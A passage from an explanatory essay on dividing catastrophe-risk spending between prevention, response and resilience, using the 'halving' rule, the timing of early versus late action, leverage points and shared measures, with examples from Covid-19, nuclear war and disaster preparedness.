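The best plan is to keep buying the cheapest remaining halving of the risk. With $170 million, the planners can buy three halvings in prevention for $70 million, two in response for $60 million and one in resilience for $40 million. These six halvings cut the risk to 1/64 of its original level. If the planners spent only on prevention, they would get four halvings for $150 million and could not afford a fifth, so the risk would fall only to 1/16. After the six halvings, the next one costs $80 million in every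 layer, so moving money between layers would not help.

Spreading the money makes less sense with a small budget. With $30 million, the planners can buy two halvings and should spend nothing on resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers only when the total budget is fairly large.

For a single charity, the relevant total includes what everyone else spends. If governments have already done a lot to keep terrorists away from dangerous pathogens but little to develop technology that slows an engineered pandemic, the charity may be able to halve the risk more cheaply in the second area. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people neglect the late layers because they rarely see a disaster get that far. Anyone who prepares for one also receives only a small share of the benefit. But neglect is weak evidence that the risk can be halved cheaply, since people may have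 avoided a problem because it is hard.

### The case for acting early

When a threat grows quickly, delay makes it harder to stop. If an outbreak doubles every week, 100 cases become 1,600 in four weeks, and contact tracers have 16 times as many patients to follow up.

The UK entered a mandatory lockdown on 23 March 2020. Modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* suggests that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. That is 48 per cent of the deaths in the first wave, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*. The inquiry also found that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

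People who act early also have their full capacity to respond. In the four-stage example in which each failure weakens the response, 25.6 per cent of processes reached the end. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of correction at the last stage would lower that share to 22.7 per cent. The same increase at the first stage would lower it to 20.5 per cent, or to 17.5 per cent if the extra capacity also helped at the later stages.

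*Disempowerment spirals* concludes that endgames matter less than they appear to, because the point of no return comes earlier. This fits the halving rule, since late in a spiral the pass probability is close to 100 per cent and hard to halve. The essay recommends noticing and containing problems while they are small, and strengthening response capacity in general, because nobody knows which threat will come first.

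An early correction also prevents harm that would occur before a later one. For example, shelters might save humanity from a virus that had already killed a billion people.

Uncertainty about when a threat will arrive is a further reason to act early. If it comes soon, only people working today can reduce it, whereas a later threat will get many more years of work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumes that when a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much total effort.

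He applied this to advanced AI, comparing its arrival within 20 years with its arrival 20 to 70 years away. Researchers at his institute gave median estimates that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work on it would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. But in a second model, in which work done now attracts more people to the field, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five to eight people estimated each number, and their answers differed widely, so the result mainly shows that a threat can deserve attention even if it will probably not come soon.

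### The case for waiting

People who wait to act usually know more. In early 2020 the British government had too few tests to see how far Covid-19 had spread, and by 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. Cotton-Barratt cites Ord's argument that work on a specific danger is often better done later, when people can see what would help. Ord would use the earlier years to choose the right direction and get more people working on the problem.

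Waiting also avoids spending money on threats that would have died out anyway. Suppose 100 suspicious clusters of disease appear, and 20 will escape their towns if nobody acts. Containing every cluster immediately costs $1 million each, or $100 million in total. If the government waits, it has only 20 outbreaks to stop, so waiting is cheaper as long as stopping each one costs less than $5 million. In general, if a threat passes a stage with probability q, acting before that stage is cheaper only when acting afterwards would cost more than 1/q times as much per case. That is five times as much in this example, where q = 0.2, and a hundred times as much when q = 0.01.

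This comparison assumes that both responses would work equally well and leaves out the people who fall ill in the meantime, so it is too favourable to waiting. It still shows why a government might trace contacts around every cluster but close schools only after an outbreak has spread. False alarms can also damage trust. Cotton-Barratt warns that people who confidently predict a threat that does not arrive on schedule may find it harder to get attention for it later.

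Late action is often more popular too. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but on average showed no response to spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. They suggest that voters may respond more to relief because it mostly reaches people as direct payments, while preparedness often pays for shared projects. Another reason they suggest is that voters cannot see the damage a flood barrier prevented, and the president who paid for it may have left office by the time it is needed.

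Later research suggests that governments may not have to wait for a disaster to win more support for preparedness if they explain what they are preventing. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people oppose such spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never experienced a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study, argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness.

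The strongest argument for the late layers is that they can protect against several causes. A nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact need different kinds of prevention, but all three could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Research on foods that need little sunlight to produce would help after any of them, even if nobody had foreseen it.

### Leverage points and shared measures

Some processes do most of their damage in one step. Suppose a border clash kills 1,000 people and could set off a nuclear strike that would raise the toll to a million. Preventing the strike would prevent 99.9 per cent of the deaths. By contrast, suppose an epidemic grows from 1,000 cases to about a million through ten doublings. Preventing one doubling would prevent only half the cases.

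Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think such *leverage points* are most common in technologies and institutions that people designed to concentrate power or control. The decision to launch nuclear weapons is one example. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimate that moving missile submarines away from enemy coasts would cut the median risk of accidental war by two thirds, or about one and a half halvings. Any plan must still work during the disaster itself, so instructions for a power cut, for example, should not exist only on computers.

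A measure that helps against several risks should get credit for all of them. Suppose three threats have extinction risks of 10, 5 and 2 in 10,000. A measure that halves the largest lowers the total by 5 in 10,000. Food research that halves all three lowers it by 8.5 in 10,000, which justifies spending up to 1.7 times as much on it. Restricting access to dangerous information could similarly hinder many malicious groups.

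Early-warning systems also serve several purposes. The Climate Centre, which works with the Red Cross and Red Crescent, reports that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave can cut losses by 30 per cent, and that spending $800 million on such systems in developing countries would save $3 billion to $16 billion a year. These figures are for ordinary disasters, which happen often enough for people to test and improve the systems.

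### When one stage affects another

The halving rule works only if the other probabilities stay the same. If travel restrictions halve the chance of a global pandemic but delay a treatment, making extinction 1.5 times as likely once a pandemic occurs, the total risk falls by a quarter instead of a half. If the delay more than doubled the chance of extinction after a pandemic, the restrictions would increase the total risk.

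Blame can have this kind of mixed effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect people to take fewer risks if they face more blame for creating or hiding dangers. But the threat of blame also gives them a reason to conceal an accident. A laboratory that fears ruin may have fewer leaks but report them later, which improves prevention and weakens response. The researchers conclude that the rules must be enforceable, so that hiding a leak is not safer than reporting it.

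A measure can also stop many cases but few of the most dangerous ones. In the fuller version of the virus example, the one virus in five that spreads unnoticed for weeks accounts for 96 per cent of the extinction risk. If a new programme halves the chance of global spread for the ordinary viruses but does nothing about these hidden ones, the average chance of global spread falls by a fifth, from 20 to 16 per cent, but the chance of extinction falls by only 2 per cent. A programme that halved the chance of global spread only for the hidden viruses, perhaps by testing sewage, would cut the chance of extinction by 48 per cent.

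### Counting deaths short of extinction

All halvings count equally under the rule because it measures only the risk of extinction. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt himself calls caring only about extinction "a slightly weird position". The table shows what each halving would achieve with the simpler virus figures, assuming that a contained outbreak kills one million people, a global catastrophe one billion and extinction eight billion.

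| | Cut in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided | The same, if extinction counts 100 times over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of an outbreak | 50% | 10.7 million | 90 million |
| Halve the chance of global spread | 50% | 10.7 million | 90 million |
| Halve the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone | 50% | 0.7 million | 80 million |

If only present deaths count, halving the chance that the resilience layer fails is worth about a fifteenth as much as doing the same for either of the other layers. If extinction is 100 times worse than its death toll, because it also prevents all future generations, halving the chance of failure is again worth almost the same in all three layers.

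One objection, based on expected value, is that even people who care about the distant future should favour the earlier layers. Huge catastrophes are rare, and this can outweigh the extra value that saving a life may have when fewer survivors are left to rebuild. Suppose a disaster that kills ten times as many people is one-fortieth as likely. The larger disasters then account for a quarter as many expected deaths, so saving a life in one would have to be worth more than four times as much to justify equal spending. On this view, prevention should get more money than response, and response more than resilience.

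The objection depends on the largest disasters being as rare as the pattern of smaller ones suggests. New technologies might cause extreme disasters in ways that have no smaller equivalent, and there are no records to settle the matter. The objection also measures benefit by individual lives saved, which is an indirect way to measure the chance of extinction. Still, governments have to care about ordinary deaths too, so it gives them a good reason to spend more on prevention and response than the halving rule alone suggests. It does not justify spending nothing on resilience if the first halving there is cheap.

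### Choosing where to act

A planner can combine these points in six steps:

1. Decide how much deaths short of extinction count, and estimate what everyone together is likely to spend.
2. For each stage, write down why threats get through it. Set aside any stage with a pass probability near 100 per cent, unless the reason is that nobody has tried to stop them.
3. Estimate what the next halving would cost at each remaining stage, and give each measure credit for the other risks it reduces.
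4. Adjust for side effects on the other stages, and check that the measure stops the cases most likely to reach the end.
5. If a measure can wait, compare its cost now with its cost after the next stage, using the 1/q test. Begin now if the window may close first or if failure would weaken the response.
6. Buy the cheapest halving, estimate the costs again, and repeat until the money runs out.

Several facts could change the answer. A more reliable alarm would make early action cheaper by reducing the number of false alarms. Evidence that officials were losing the ability to respond would also favour acting sooner. If a cheap new vaccine method made it possible to stop epidemics after they had spread, planners could wait longer.

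Cotton-Barratt thinks that, after years of research, he might put the chance that a collapsed society would die out above 10 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. Halving the risk of collapse would prevent at least a hundred times as much extinction risk in the first case as in the second, whichever layer the reduction came from. This uncertainty therefore affects how much to spend on preventing collapse, rather than on threats that could kill everyone directly, more than it affects how to divide the money between layers.
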